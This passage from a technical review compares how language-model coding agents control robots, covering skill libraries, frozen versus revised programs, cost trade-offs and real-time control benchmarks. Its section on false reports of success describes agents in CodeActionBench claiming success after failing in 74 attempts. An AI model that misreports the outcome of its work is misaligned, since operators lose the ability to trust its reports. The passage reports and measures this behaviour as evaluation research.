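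In SpeedRunner's library, functions called each other in 14.9% of the possible pairs, compared with 0.05% in Voyager's. These figures exaggerate the difference in reuse, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of functions. The comparison also put Voyager at a disadvantage, because it normally retries a task in the same world and couldn't here. SpeedRunner scored highest, but every method unlocked less than 30% of the game's achievements on average. SpeedRunner did much better in BabyAI, a grid world with more repetitive tasks. With a library, its success rate there rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, and the model wrote about an eighth as much text.

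### CaP-Agent0's nine functions

Voyager stores a program for each task, whereas CaP-Agent0's library contains only general helper functions. Fu and colleagues noticed that capable models given only low-level primitives kept writing similar helpers. They collected every successful program from tier S3, across all 12 models and seven tasks, and extracted the function definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then picked out logic that recurred often and wasn't tied to one task. A single pass produced nine functions.

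Pooling the programs has two advantages. A helper that several models wrote for several tasks is less likely to depend on one scene, and a library of nine functions is small enough to manage without a search. But a helper that appears often can still be wrong, because models can share a mistake and a program can succeed despite a faulty helper.

The nine helper functions also came from the same seven tasks on which Fu and colleagues then tested CaP-Agent0. The tests on LIBERO-PRO and BEHAVIOR used new tasks, but they measured the whole agent, so they don't show how much the functions contributed.

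### ASPIRE

ASPIRE stores lessons from debugging. A coordinator assigns each task to a coding agent, which writes a program and tests it in simulation. For every primitive call, the system records the inputs, outputs and status, along with camera images from just before and after. This execution trace helps the agent find the step that failed.

In one BEHAVIOR task, the robot found a radio but never reached it. The trace showed that perception had worked but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The target position was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, too close for the collision checker. The agent changed the program to try several angles of approach to the radio, and this worked.

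The library then stores this as advice that describes the symptom, when the advice applies and what to do, with a code sketch where useful. Before the coordinator accepts an entry, a new agent has to reproduce the success on the original task using only the proposed skill. This is a stricter test than Voyager's, because the new agent doesn't inherit the first agent's reasoning or a half-finished scene.

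Debugging can get stuck on small repairs to a bad approach, so ASPIRE adds an evolutionary search. In each round, the model writes several new programs based on the best three so far and the traces of their failures. The system runs them on practice arrangements and keeps the results for the next round. It stops when a program scores high enough or the budget runs out, then tests the best one on new arrangements.

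On 60 short LIBERO-PRO tasks, each program had 15 practice arrangements and 50 test arrangements.

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without traces or search | 14% |
| ASPIRE with Opus 4.6, without search | 62% |
| ASPIRE with Opus 4.6, with search | 72% |
| ASPIRE with Opus 5.5, without search | 98.9% |

ASPIRE could practise each task beforehand, while CaP-Agent0 wrote new code during each trial, so the difference between their results mainly reflects the effect of practice. ASPIRE averaged 81% on the seven CaP-Bench tasks with Opus 4.6 and 100% with Opus 5.5. On the peg task, where CaP-Agent0 scored zero, changing only the model raised ASPIRE's success rate from 9% to 100%.

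Strong models hardly need a library when they can practice a task this much. On ten LIBERO-PRO tasks, Opus 5.5 reached 99.2% starting from an empty library and 97% in a run that carried skills over from task to task. *ASPIRE* isolates the library's effect better in a test without practice, where Opus 4.6 wrote one program for each of 20 longer tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with an empty library, 13.7% with skills from 25 other tasks, 21.5% with skills from 50, and 30.5% with skills from 90.

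Results on individual tasks changed much more than the average. When the number of source tasks rose from 50 to 90, success fell on eight of the 20 test tasks. On one version of a task with a stove and a moka pot, it dropped from 68% to 26%. Misleading stored skills may be the cause, since ASPIRE checks a skill only once, when adding it. Chance may also play a part, since the finished programs from three separate debugging runs on a drawer task scored 0%, 100% and 0%.

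### Moving skills to other tasks and robots

Advice learned in simulation also helped on a real robot with a different body. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 programmed a two-armed robot, both with and without a skill that ASPIRE had learned on a simulated Franka arm. Debugging effort was measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Task | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill | Success without | Success with |
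|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 million | 5.1 million | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open or push a drawer | 334.9 million | 81.7 million | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The agent still had to write and debug new code for the robot. RECENT, a system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), reuses the code itself. It keeps the strategy of a stored program, and a small model rewrites only the parts that depend on the robot's body.

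Skills from earlier tasks help with some new tasks but not others. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), agents wrote programs for eight new tasks on a real robot. Average success was 40.0% with a library of earlier skills and 21.3% without it. Success rose by 50 percentage points on each of two tasks, but did not improve on three others, including pushing a T-shaped block and filling an egg holder.

The benefit of a skill library also depends on the strength of the model. Across 1,510 pairs of models and tasks, *SEAR* (2026) reports that a library adds 8 to 10 points, but weak models rarely used the code they had saved. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only 20% of its programs for one set of tasks. In some failures, a model copied thresholds and offsets from an earlier scene and kept adjusting them after they had stopped working.

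### Adapting written procedures with a local model

Skill documents can reduce this problem by separating the procedure from the measurements. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) wrote six such documents for a real UR3e arm, each covering one example, such as stacking two blue cups. Each document gives the steps, checks and known pitfalls. It also lists values such as colour thresholds and grasp heights, explains how to measure them, and marks them as valid only for the object in that example.

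Qwen3.8-27B, running on a single workstation, then had to handle other objects. The model read the relevant document, wrote code to measure the scene and move the arm, and checked the result. The robot's own software ran the fastest feedback loops, such as lowering the hand in small steps until it touched something.

| Task | Successes without human help |
|---|---|
| Stack or sort other cups (five tasks) | 20 of 25 |
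| Put a cube in its hole | 4 of 5 |
| Put a triangular prism in its hole | 1 of 5 |
| Put a rectangular beam in its hole | 2 of 5 |
| Stack five rings on a rod | 3 of 5 |

The document for the sorting toy covered a cylinder, which fits its hole at any wrist angle. The prism fits only at angles 120 degrees apart, and the beam at angles 180 degrees apart. In one prism trial, the agent spent forty minutes varying the angle or the position, but never both at once. In a cube trial, it mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and measured the clearance in nine ways without questioning its choice of hole. The instruction to remeasure the object did not protect against this kind of mistake.

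Talwar and colleagues didn't run the tasks without the documents, so the 30 successes in 45 trials don't show how much the documents helped. They tested reuse within a session by rearranging the objects after 17 successful trials and asking the agent to repeat the task. The agent succeeded without help in 16 of the 17 repeats, using about half as many tool calls and a third as many output tokens. But it still had its whole conversation and all its scripts, and they haven't yet tested whether a new session could get the same benefit from a saved skill.

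## Running a fixed program or letting the model revise it

When a robot fails to grasp an object, a fixed program can recover only if its code handles that failure. A language model that is shown each outcome can respond to failures nobody anticipated, but every run then costs money and takes longer.

A single task can combine fixed programs with revision by the model. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes an agent that opened a simulated drawer by writing a program for the pull. The program pulled in short bursts and stopped if the gap between the fingers fell below 8 mm, a sign that the handle might be slipping. The agent could then look at the result and choose the next step. A builder has to decide how much the robot should do between two decisions by the model.

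### Rewriting the code during a run

In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 controlled a simulated arm by writing a short Python function. The simulator called this function at every step with new readings, including the exact positions of the objects. Every 50 steps, the model received new camera images, its previous code and the actions that code had produced, and rewrote the function. An episode lasted up to 500 steps, so the model wrote up to about ten versions.

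In the comparison version, the model wrote one function at the start, and the simulator used it for the whole episode. Naouali and colleagues call this version open loop, but the function still received new readings at every step, so it could run closed loop even though its code was fixed. Across 57 tasks, each attempted once, the system succeeded in 20 (35.1%) with rewriting and 2 (3.5%) without.

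Rewriting the code rescued some failed grasps. In 55 of a larger set of 75 pick-and-place episodes, the robot missed at least one grasp. In 15 of those 55, it lifted the object using a later version of the code, typically three rewrites after the miss.

The tenfold gap probably overstates the benefit. The prompt includes an instruction to handle only the next phase of the task, and each of its worked examples covers a single phase, such as closing the gripper on a milk carton. If the frozen version used the same prompt, many of its programs may have lacked the later phases. The frozen program also received the object's height at every step, so its code could have checked for a missed grasp and tried again, although Naouali and colleagues assume that a frozen program can't recover from one.

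*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had tools that each carry out a whole motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, the model inspected the scene and wrote a program that called the tools and branched on their results. In the other, it chose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. Across five simulated tasks, the programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes and the call-by-call method in 28. In matched episodes, the call-by-call method alone succeeded 17 times and the program alone once.

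Writing a program for a single run also saved little time. Astra's episodes averaged 7.0 minutes when it wrote a program, including the time to write it, and 9.4 minutes when it made a decision after each call. Opus was slower with a program, averaging 15.1 minutes compared with 13.4. However, the models wrote each program for one episode and had no chance to correct it after a failed run. A program that an agent has debugged over many trials may do much better.

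### Code or single tool calls

A model can respond to results during a task without writing code, by calling one function at a time. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with writing code, using ten models, the newest from 2025, and 54 instructions for moving objects. A planning agent issued one subtask at a time, such as putting a lemon in the trash. An executing agent then either wrote a short program for the subtask or made tool calls one at a time, reading each reply before making the next call. Both methods used the same eight functions. The scores give half credit for partly solved instructions.

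| Model | Score, code | Score, tool calls | Time, code | Time, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.6% | 93.5% | 33 s | 83 s |
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 85.2% | 146 s | 114 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3% | 85.2% | 70 s | 162 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 87.0% | 53 s | 117 s |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 84.3% | 14.8% | 25 s | 161 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 3.7% | 20 s | 36 s |

Three of the four large models took less than half as long with code, and only Gemini lost much accuracy. The small models often failed to complete a chain of tool calls but could write a usable short program. Nothing physically unexpected could happen in the test, because the software returned placeholder positions and accepted every correctly formatted movement. Three language models graded the chosen actions. The results therefore support using code to express a known sequence quickly, but they don't show which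 method recovers better from a failed grasp.

### Agent as Policy on a real robot

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* tests the model loop on physical tasks harder than picking and placing. Its system, Agent as Policy, uses an ordinary coding agent (GPT-6 Astra in the main tests) to control a six-joint arm with a two-finger gripper. A preparation agent turns the instructions, any reference photos or videos, and the robot's documentation into a task definition. An execution agent then carries out the task.

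The execution agent controls the robot through a command-line program with seven commands. `state` returns the joint angles, the hand's pose and the gripper opening, and `frames` saves camera images, with depth from the wrist camera if requested. `move_ee` moves the hand to a position and orientation, `move_joints` sets joint angles, and `gripper` opens or closes the fingers. The other two commands report the interface's status and list the available commands. No command finds an object or plans a grasp, so the agent has to do both from the images.

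A typical cycle has four steps:

1. The agent requests images and the robot's state.
2. It writes and runs code that locates the objects and calculates a target for the hand.
3. It requests the movement. The robot's own controller computes the joint angles and runs the motor loop.
4. It reads how far the hand ended up from the target, takes new images if needed, and decides what to do next.

The cycle continues until the agent reports that the task is complete or ends the attempt. People, rather than the agent, judge whether the task succeeded.

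In one assembly run, the robot was holding a pin, but the agent didn't have the exact position of the pin's tip. The agent wrote a program that fitted a plane to depth readings from the pin's surface and then estimated the tip's position using an assumed pin length. The program calculated a corrected hand pose, which the agent used in its next movement request. The hand didn't quite reach that pose, so the agent adjusted the target and continued the insertion. The agent wrote the program after observing how the robot was holding the pin, though a program prepared in advance could contain the same geometry.

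The researchers tested the system on eight task configurations. In the assembly task, the robot had to join eight parts into four pairs after the agent had studied a video of a person doing it. Two of the pairs had less than 1 mm of clearance on each side. In the block tasks, the agent worked from a photo of the finished structure. In the dice task, the robot had to turn six dice until all showed a requested number. In the throwing task, it had to release an object in mid-swing so that it landed in a target area. Objects started in random positions, and each trial could last up to two hours. The times and model costs below are averages over successful trials.

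| Task | Successes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 |
| Build a pyramid | 10 of 10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 |
| Turn six dice | 10 of 10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 |
| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 |
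| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 |

The robot succeeded in 64 of 70 trials across varied tasks, without any training on them. But it was slow, and the time varied widely even on one task. Successful four-pair assemblies took from 16 to 59 minutes.

One assembly run shows how the model can correct a failure during a task and how much time its reasoning takes. The robot stood a tube on the table, and the tube fell over when the gripper let go. The agent saw this in the images and changed the grasp. It tilted the hand by 15 degrees for the pickup, lowered the tube upright, and withdrew the gripper to check that the tube stayed standing. A fixed program could have made this correction only if its code already included a response to a falling tube. To insert the pin, the agent enlarged a camera image to check the alignment, then lowered the pin gradually, checking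 new images until the assembled parts were stable. The run took 48.6 minutes, of which planning and reasoning took 68.2% (about 33 minutes) and robot movement took 23.5% (about 11 minutes).

How well the approach works also depends on the model. On a shorter task with two pairs of parts, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five trials, though Opus took 22 minutes on average and Astra about 9. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three trials, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none.

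### Short batches between decisions

Much of the waiting comes from asking the model about steps that usually go as expected. A faster version of Agent as Policy lets the agent submit a short batch of measurements, movements and gripper commands. The software carries them out in order and stops early if something goes wrong. With invented function names, a batch might look like this:

```
measure("nut", pixel)       # no depth reading here: stop
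move_above("nut", 0.08)     # hand misses its target pose: stop
measure_again("nut")        # closer look with the wrist camera
move_to("nut")
close_gripper()             # contact: old position no longer valid
```

If the camera has no depth reading at the chosen pixel, the software cancels the remaining steps and returns the current observations to the model. Otherwise the model makes one decision instead of five. The software also tracks which measurements are still valid. Once the gripper touches the nut, the nut may have moved, so later steps can't rely on its old position.

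The researchers tried this version on five of the eight task configurations, and it succeeded in 24 of 25 trials. Average time fell by more than half on every task, and average cost by more than 60%. Four-pair assembly took 7.6 minutes and cost $3.82, down from 37.2 minutes and $16.62. Batching may not account for the whole improvement, because the faster version also had ready-made code for converting image points into robot coordinates.

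The tools that Ge and colleagues tested also let the robot do more between decisions. With direct control, the model had to specify each target for the fingertips, which took 21 to 26 motion commands per episode. With tools that carried out whole motions, it needed 3.5 to 10, and success across four models rose from 18% to 53%. Some of that gain came from a tool made for one task, swapping blocks. On the other four tasks, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

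Longer steps don't always save time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made far fewer motion calls with the tools but finished only about 5% sooner, partly because it spent more time deciding what to do between calls. A long step also delays the response to a failure unless its code detects the failure and stops. A step can safely include a movement whose error the software can measure, but it should end before a judgment that only the model can make, such as whether a tilted part is likely to fall.

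### Programs prepared in advance

Agent as Policy also compared its system with ASPIRE, whose agents debug programs and store the lessons, and GaP, which builds programs as graphs. All three systems used GPT-6 Astra and the same robot interface. ASPIRE and GaP prepared their programs in simulation, and ASPIRE also refined its programs on the real robot before the researchers froze them.

| Task | ASPIRE, simulated | ASPIRE, real | GaP, simulated | GaP, real | Agent as Policy, real |
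|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On two-pair assembly, the difference between ASPIRE and Agent as Policy could be due to chance, because each had only five trials. The differences on the other two tasks are too large to be due to chance. ASPIRE's near-perfect scores in simulation poorly predicted how well its programs would do on the real robot.

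The researchers had to adapt both baselines to a new robot and build the simulated tasks themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would have done if its own developers had set it up. GaP's graphs were already failing most of the time in simulation, often because the solver found no joint angles for a movement or the system didn't recognise an object, but Chen and colleagues' own graphs did well in simulation. GaP's scores of zero therefore show that the adaptation failed, but not how well a working graph would handle surprises.

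Frozen programs can also succeed on real robots. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle and packing shoes. During development, a person reset the scene at most ten times per task. The agent could ask a person to demonstrate a task by moving the robot's arms by hand, or build a simulation to test a specific idea. The finished programs ran without a model choosing the actions and succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials. The average run took between 1 and 2.3 minutes, depending on the task.

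When the agent used only simulation to refine a program for inserting a charger, the program failed in all 30 real trials because the robot couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulated depth camera didn't reproduce the real camera's blind spots at close range. A program developed only on the real robot succeeded in 26 trials, and one developed on the real robot with simulation available succeeded in all 30. Each method had only one development run, so the exact ranking may not hold. But these results make it unlikely that freezing the code was the main reason for ASPIRE's failures.

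*PyRUA-REAL* compares frozen programs with online control on the same tasks. A frozen program took about 3 minutes to stack five blocks and reset the scene. An agent that wrote its code during the task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of thinking. The remaining 3.1 minutes were close to the frozen program's total, so thinking accounted for nearly all the extra time. On an eight-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the frozen program took about 17 minutes, while neither of two methods with a model in the loop finished within two hours.

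Plugging in an Ethernet cable gave the opposite result. After ten days of development, the agents still had no fixed program that worked, and all four scripted attempts failed. When GPT-6 Astra checked the scene and made decisions between programmed movements, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. Four scripted attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but using the model between movements was the only method that had worked. In one successful run, checks and pauses between movements, including some review by people, took 44% of the time.

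### When a reusable program pays for itself

Preparing ASPIRE's program for two-pair assembly cost $18.90 in model calls, after which the program could run without further calls to the coding model. Agent as Policy cost $4.47 per successful run, or $17.88 for four successes and $22.35 for five. ASPIRE's program is therefore cheaper from the fifth success onward, provided that it is reliable.

The preparation time takes longer to recover. Preparation took about 62 minutes, and each successful run of the program took 2.9 minutes instead of 9.2. This saves 6.3 minutes per success, so the program takes less total time from the tenth success onward.

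However, ASPIRE's program succeeded in only two of five attempts, and at that rate ten successes would take about 25 attempts. Someone would also have to notice the 15 failures and put the parts back, and neither calculation includes that work. The pyramid program cost $78.13 to prepare, while Agent as Policy cost $11.69 per run, so the program would pay for itself by its seventh success. At its rate of one success in ten, seven successes would take about 70 attempts.

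The break-even point also depends on the price of model calls, and cheaper calls raise it. The batched version of Agent as Policy built the pyramid for $4.19, so the prepared program would need 19 successes to pay for itself. A model running on the builder's own computer has no per-call fee, so a prepared program mainly saves time. One such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, packed four objects into a box in all five real trials, taking 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 minutes and $2.49 for GPT-6 Astra.

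A builder can start with one method and move to the other. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent first controls the robot directly through tool calls, then gradually moves its decisions into code. Once the program seems reliable, it runs on its own in a new scene while the agent monitors its logs for emergencies. This order makes sense because the early runs show which surprises the fixed program will have to handle.

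### Where attempts fail in CodeActionBench

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general-purpose models can control a robot from ordinary colour images, without the wrist-mounted depth camera that Agent as Policy had. It has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, from pressing a stapler to hanging a mug on a rack. The agent gets no depth images, object positions, object detector or grasp planner. To locate an object, it can move a wrist camera, mark the same point in images taken before and after the move, and have a tool calculate the point's position.

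The agent can call tools one at a time or combine them in a Python program, and it can revise its approach after each result. Every task limits the number of tool calls and the simulated seconds of movement, and a whole program counts as one call. Lyu and colleagues wrote reference solutions with access to the exact scene data and confirmed that all 25 tasks can be solved within these limits.

The researchers tested nine configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Seven used the researchers' own harness, one used Claude Code and one used Codex. Each configuration made three attempts at every task, for 675 attempts in total. Each task always used the same scene, so the scores don't measure how well an agent handles new arrangements. In the table, a false success claim means the agent reported success after failing.

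| Model and harness | Successes in 75 attempts | Tasks solved at least once | False success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 (73.3%) | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 37 (49.3%) | 19 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 (45.3%) | 14 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 (20.0%) | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 (16.0%) | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 (14.7%) | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 (12.0%) | 6 | 5 |
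| Kimi K3 | 9 (12.0%) | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 (2.7%) | 2 | 1 |

Lyu and colleagues used recordings of the attempts to find the earliest stage at which each of the 491 failures went wrong:

| Stage | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| No confirmed arrival of the hand at the right place | 280 |
| Arrival or contact, but no confirmed control of the object | 77 |
| Hand at the right place, but the required result missing or later lost | 122 |
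| Everything done except the final gripper condition | 6 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Weaker configurations mostly failed at the first stage. The six lowest-scoring ones each had 34 to 51 failures without a confirmed arrival, while GPT-6 Astra had 8. Astra's other 12 failures came later, when the robot had to hold an object, place it precisely or keep it where it belonged. Better object localisation would therefore probably help a weak model most, while a strong one needs better contact control and more checks after each grasp.

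Astra used triangulation from camera images in all 75 attempts. The two Opus configurations relied more on touch. In 138 of their 150 attempts, they moved the gripper until it made contact. Touch can give an accurate position, but it can also move the object. Lyu and colleagues didn't give the models the same method to use, so the difference in methods may not explain Astra's higher score.

Faulty code explains few of the failures. Only 10 of Astra's 2,167 programs crashed or broke the rules of the programming environment, but the robot failed to complete 14.8% of the movements it started or planned. The four highest-scoring configurations sent most of their tool calls as programs, which saved calls. They reached the call limit in 19 of 300 attempts, compared with 212 of 375 for the other five. Writing programs wasn't enough to ensure success, though, since Gemini used them for 87% of its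 calls and succeeded in only 20% of attempts.

### False reports of success

In CodeActionBench, an agent ends an attempt by calling `done` and stating whether it succeeded. A hidden checker determines the real result, which the agent never sees. Of the 491 failed attempts, 345 ended without a verdict from the agent, nearly always because it had reached a limit. The agent correctly reported failure in 72 others and claimed success in 74, so when it gave a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong about half the time.

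The opposite mistake was rare. Only two successful attempts ended with a report of failure.

How far a builder can trust a model's report of success depends on the model. Astra was right 54 of the 57 times it reported success, while the two Opus configurations were right 66 of 90 times. If a harness stored a program as a reusable skill whenever Opus reported success, more than a quarter of the stored programs would come from failed attempts.

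## Control in real time

A robot handling a block or a towel loses only time when it waits for a language model, because the object stays still. A moving object may be out of reach by the time the model answers. A ball rolling at 1 m/s travels 10 m during a ten-second model call, but only 5 cm between two steps of a program that runs at 20 Hz (20 times a second).

A large model can take more than ten seconds per call. *AgentMem* (2026) lists reported averages of 18.3 and 18.6 seconds for two systems in which a large model steers a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answering without extended reasoning make about 0.2 to 0.4 decisions per second, and estimates that controlling the joints of a legged robot takes about 83 per second.

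| What makes the decisions | Time between decisions | How far the ball travels |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, as reported for two robot systems | About 18 s | 18 m |
| Model without extended reasoning | 2.5 to 5 s | 2.5 to 5 m |
| Small model on a local graphics card | 0.7 to 1 s | 70 cm to 1 m |
| Program at 20 Hz | 50 ms | 5 cm |
| Joint controller at 83 Hz | 12 ms | 1.2 cm |

A robot can compensate for a delay by aiming where the ball will be, but the prediction error grows with the delay. If a ball starts at 1 m/s and a carpet slows it by 0.2 m/s every second, it stops after five seconds and 2.5 m. A model that assumes a constant speed over its ten-second delay sends the hand 7.5 m too far. A program that makes the same wrong assumption but measures again after 50 ms is off by only a quarter of a millimetre by then.

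The program has delays of its own. If the camera, detector and motors together take 150 ms, then at 1 m/s a program running at 20 Hz acts on positions that are 15 cm out of date, even though it gets a new one every 5 cm. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting the age of the observation behind each action, measured from image capture until the action takes effect. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures only from the end of an observation request to the sending of the next action, which leaves out the time the image takes to arrive and the time the arm takes to respond. *VLALagBench* (2026), which studies trained networks, attributes the effect of delay on success to both outdated observations and the time the robot spends idle.

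Pausing a simulator while the model generates its output hides the effects of delay, and success rates may not reveal them even when the simulator keeps running. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* cites a test called RT-Safe, in which agents completed 91.3% of tasks with the simulator paused and 94.1% with it running. But collisions rose more than twelvefold when it kept running, and the share of runs that finished without a safety problem fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

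### The Embodied First Exam

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) directly measured the effect of a running clock. Their benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, including arms, humanoids, four-legged robots, drones and a wheeled car. The tasks range from untying knots and assembling furniture to playing full badminton matches, and one group tests whether agents refuse dangerous requests. A coding agent gets an instruction and access to the robot, then decides for itself whether to choose every action, write a program or train a neural network.

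Each task can run in up to three settings, with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit:

| Setting | What the agent can observe | Resets | While the agent thinks | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Camera images and joint readings | None, or 3 to 50 in some groups of tasks | The simulation pauses | The live run |
| Realtime | The same as Standard | The same as Standard | The simulation keeps running | The live run |
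| Privileged | The exact state of every object | Unlimited | The agent decides when its own simulator advances | Usually a recorded list of commands |

In the Privileged setting, the grader replays the recorded commands from the same starting scene, without feedback. A high score shows that an agent can find a motion that works once in a known scene. Only two groups of tasks in this setting, where the answer is a program, test whether the agent can write a controller.

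The Realtime setting needs a different kind of movement command from the ones in CaP-X, which returned only when the arm had stopped. The agent sends a short series of commands, called a chunk, and the call returns at once. The new chunk replaces the commands still in the queue, from whichever step the agent specifies. If the queue runs out, the robot holds its last target. With invented function names, a program for catching a ball could use this as follows:

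```
while ball_in_play():
    ball = locate(newest_images())                  # new on every pass
    target = ball.position + ball.velocity * 0.15   # allow for 150 ms of delay
    send(path_to(target), start=next_step)          # returns at once
```

While the arm is moving, each pass corrects the path that the previous pass sent. Some simulations need too much computation to run at full speed, so Wang and colleagues slow them down, for example to half speed. At half speed, the agent has twice as long to compute as it would on a physical robot.

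The main results come from a core set of 456 hard tasks. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that seemed easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna had solved, so scores on the full exam would be higher. Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, so this selection may have removed tasks that suit Astra. Each of the eight agents made one attempt per test.

| Model and harness | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
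|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity CLI | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Claude Code | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity CLI | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Claude Code | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% |
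| GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Code | 2.4% | 9.7% | 0% |

The harness also affects performance. In the Standard setting, Astra's success rate was 34% in Codex and 22% in Claude Code.

The Standard and Realtime columns cover different tasks, so Astra's similar scores in the two don't show whether the clock made a difference. The fair comparison uses the 54 tasks that ran both ways. On these, Astra solved 23 with the simulation paused and 17 with it running, Opus solved 10 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5. With one attempt per task, chance could explain some of the drop for any one agent, but all three solved at least six fewer tasks, and their combined total fell from 48 to 26. Astra kept about three quarters of its total, while the other two kept 40% or less.

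Other language models labelled the visible faults in the failed attempts. They found timing errors, meaning actions taken too early or too late, in 16% of the Realtime failures and 2% of the Standard ones. Among the Realtime failures, inaccurate positions (21%), problems with balance or walking (18%), and hands that never made the contact they needed (17%) were all more common than timing errors.

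Pausing the simulation for the model doesn't prevent every failure to react. In one Standard test, Opus had a robot pick up two sheets of plywood, then drove it backwards and sideways with a single command. The agent didn't check the camera images during that movement, and the robot hit a curb and tipped over. Shorter commands would have given the agent chances to react, because the simulator pauses between commands but not while one is running.

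### How the agents chose to control the robots

To find out how agents used their freedom, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent read the logs of 1,489 randomly chosen attempts. It labelled each one with the method that had produced the graded result:

| Label | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Sent one chunk, looked at images or readings, then chose the next |
| Open-loop program | Computed the whole motion in advance and ran it without feedback |
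| Closed-loop program | Wrote code that reads sensors or the simulator's state at every control step or chunk, and adjusts the commands |
| Parameter search | Wrote code that tries many runs, or runs an optimizer, to find a motion that passes |
| Trained policy | Trained a policy, such as a neural network, which then controlled the robot |

Direct control keeps the model in the control loop, whereas a closed-loop program runs the loop itself. In the Standard setting, 61% of attempts used direct control. In the Privileged setting, 82% computed the motion in a program. In the Realtime setting, 97% used a program, and in 82% the program itself ran the control loop. Only six of the 1,489 attempts were labeled "trained policy".

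The pattern makes sense because, if the world stops while the model computes its next action, choosing each action from a fresh image uses only working time. If the world keeps moving, the model's reactions have to be coded beforehand. But the shift can't be attributed to timing alone, because the Realtime tasks have moving objects or opponents, while many of the Standard tasks involve objects that stay put. Astra also changed its method between settings on the same task, which was to put three bottles in a bin. In the Privileged setting, it wrote a script using the simulator's ready-made motions and submitted an answer after five minutes. In the Standard setting, it sent one command at a time and checked the images after each. It knocked a bottle over, picked it up again and finished about 30 seconds before the time limit.

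Most programs in the Privileged setting were closed-loop, and 114 of 549 searched for a motion by trial and error. The Privileged figure is easy to misread, however, because the agent usually submitted only the commands its program had produced. The program may have corrected a slipping block twenty times while the agent was recording the motion, but during grading the robot repeats those corrections whether or not the block slips.

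An agent assigned the labels, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. The categories are also broad. Closed loop includes programs that read the camera every few milliseconds and programs that read it once per chunk, which may respond much too late to catch a ball. Attempts that switched method midway or used two methods equally count as mixed. For a soccer task, the researchers used the code, the use of graphics memory and the agent's final report to check whether agents had trained a policy. The three sources agreed on every Standard and Realtime attempt that had a graphics processor. That check covers training on one task, not the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop programs. Still, a few wrong labels could not explain the gap between 61% direct control and 97% programs.

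### From a running loop to a working one

Most Realtime attempts used a program to run the control loop, but few succeeded. The eight agents passed 33 of their 432 Realtime tests, or 7.6%. If programs were as common across all of these attempts as in the sample, about 354 attempts used one. Even if all 33 successes were among those, more than 90% of them failed.

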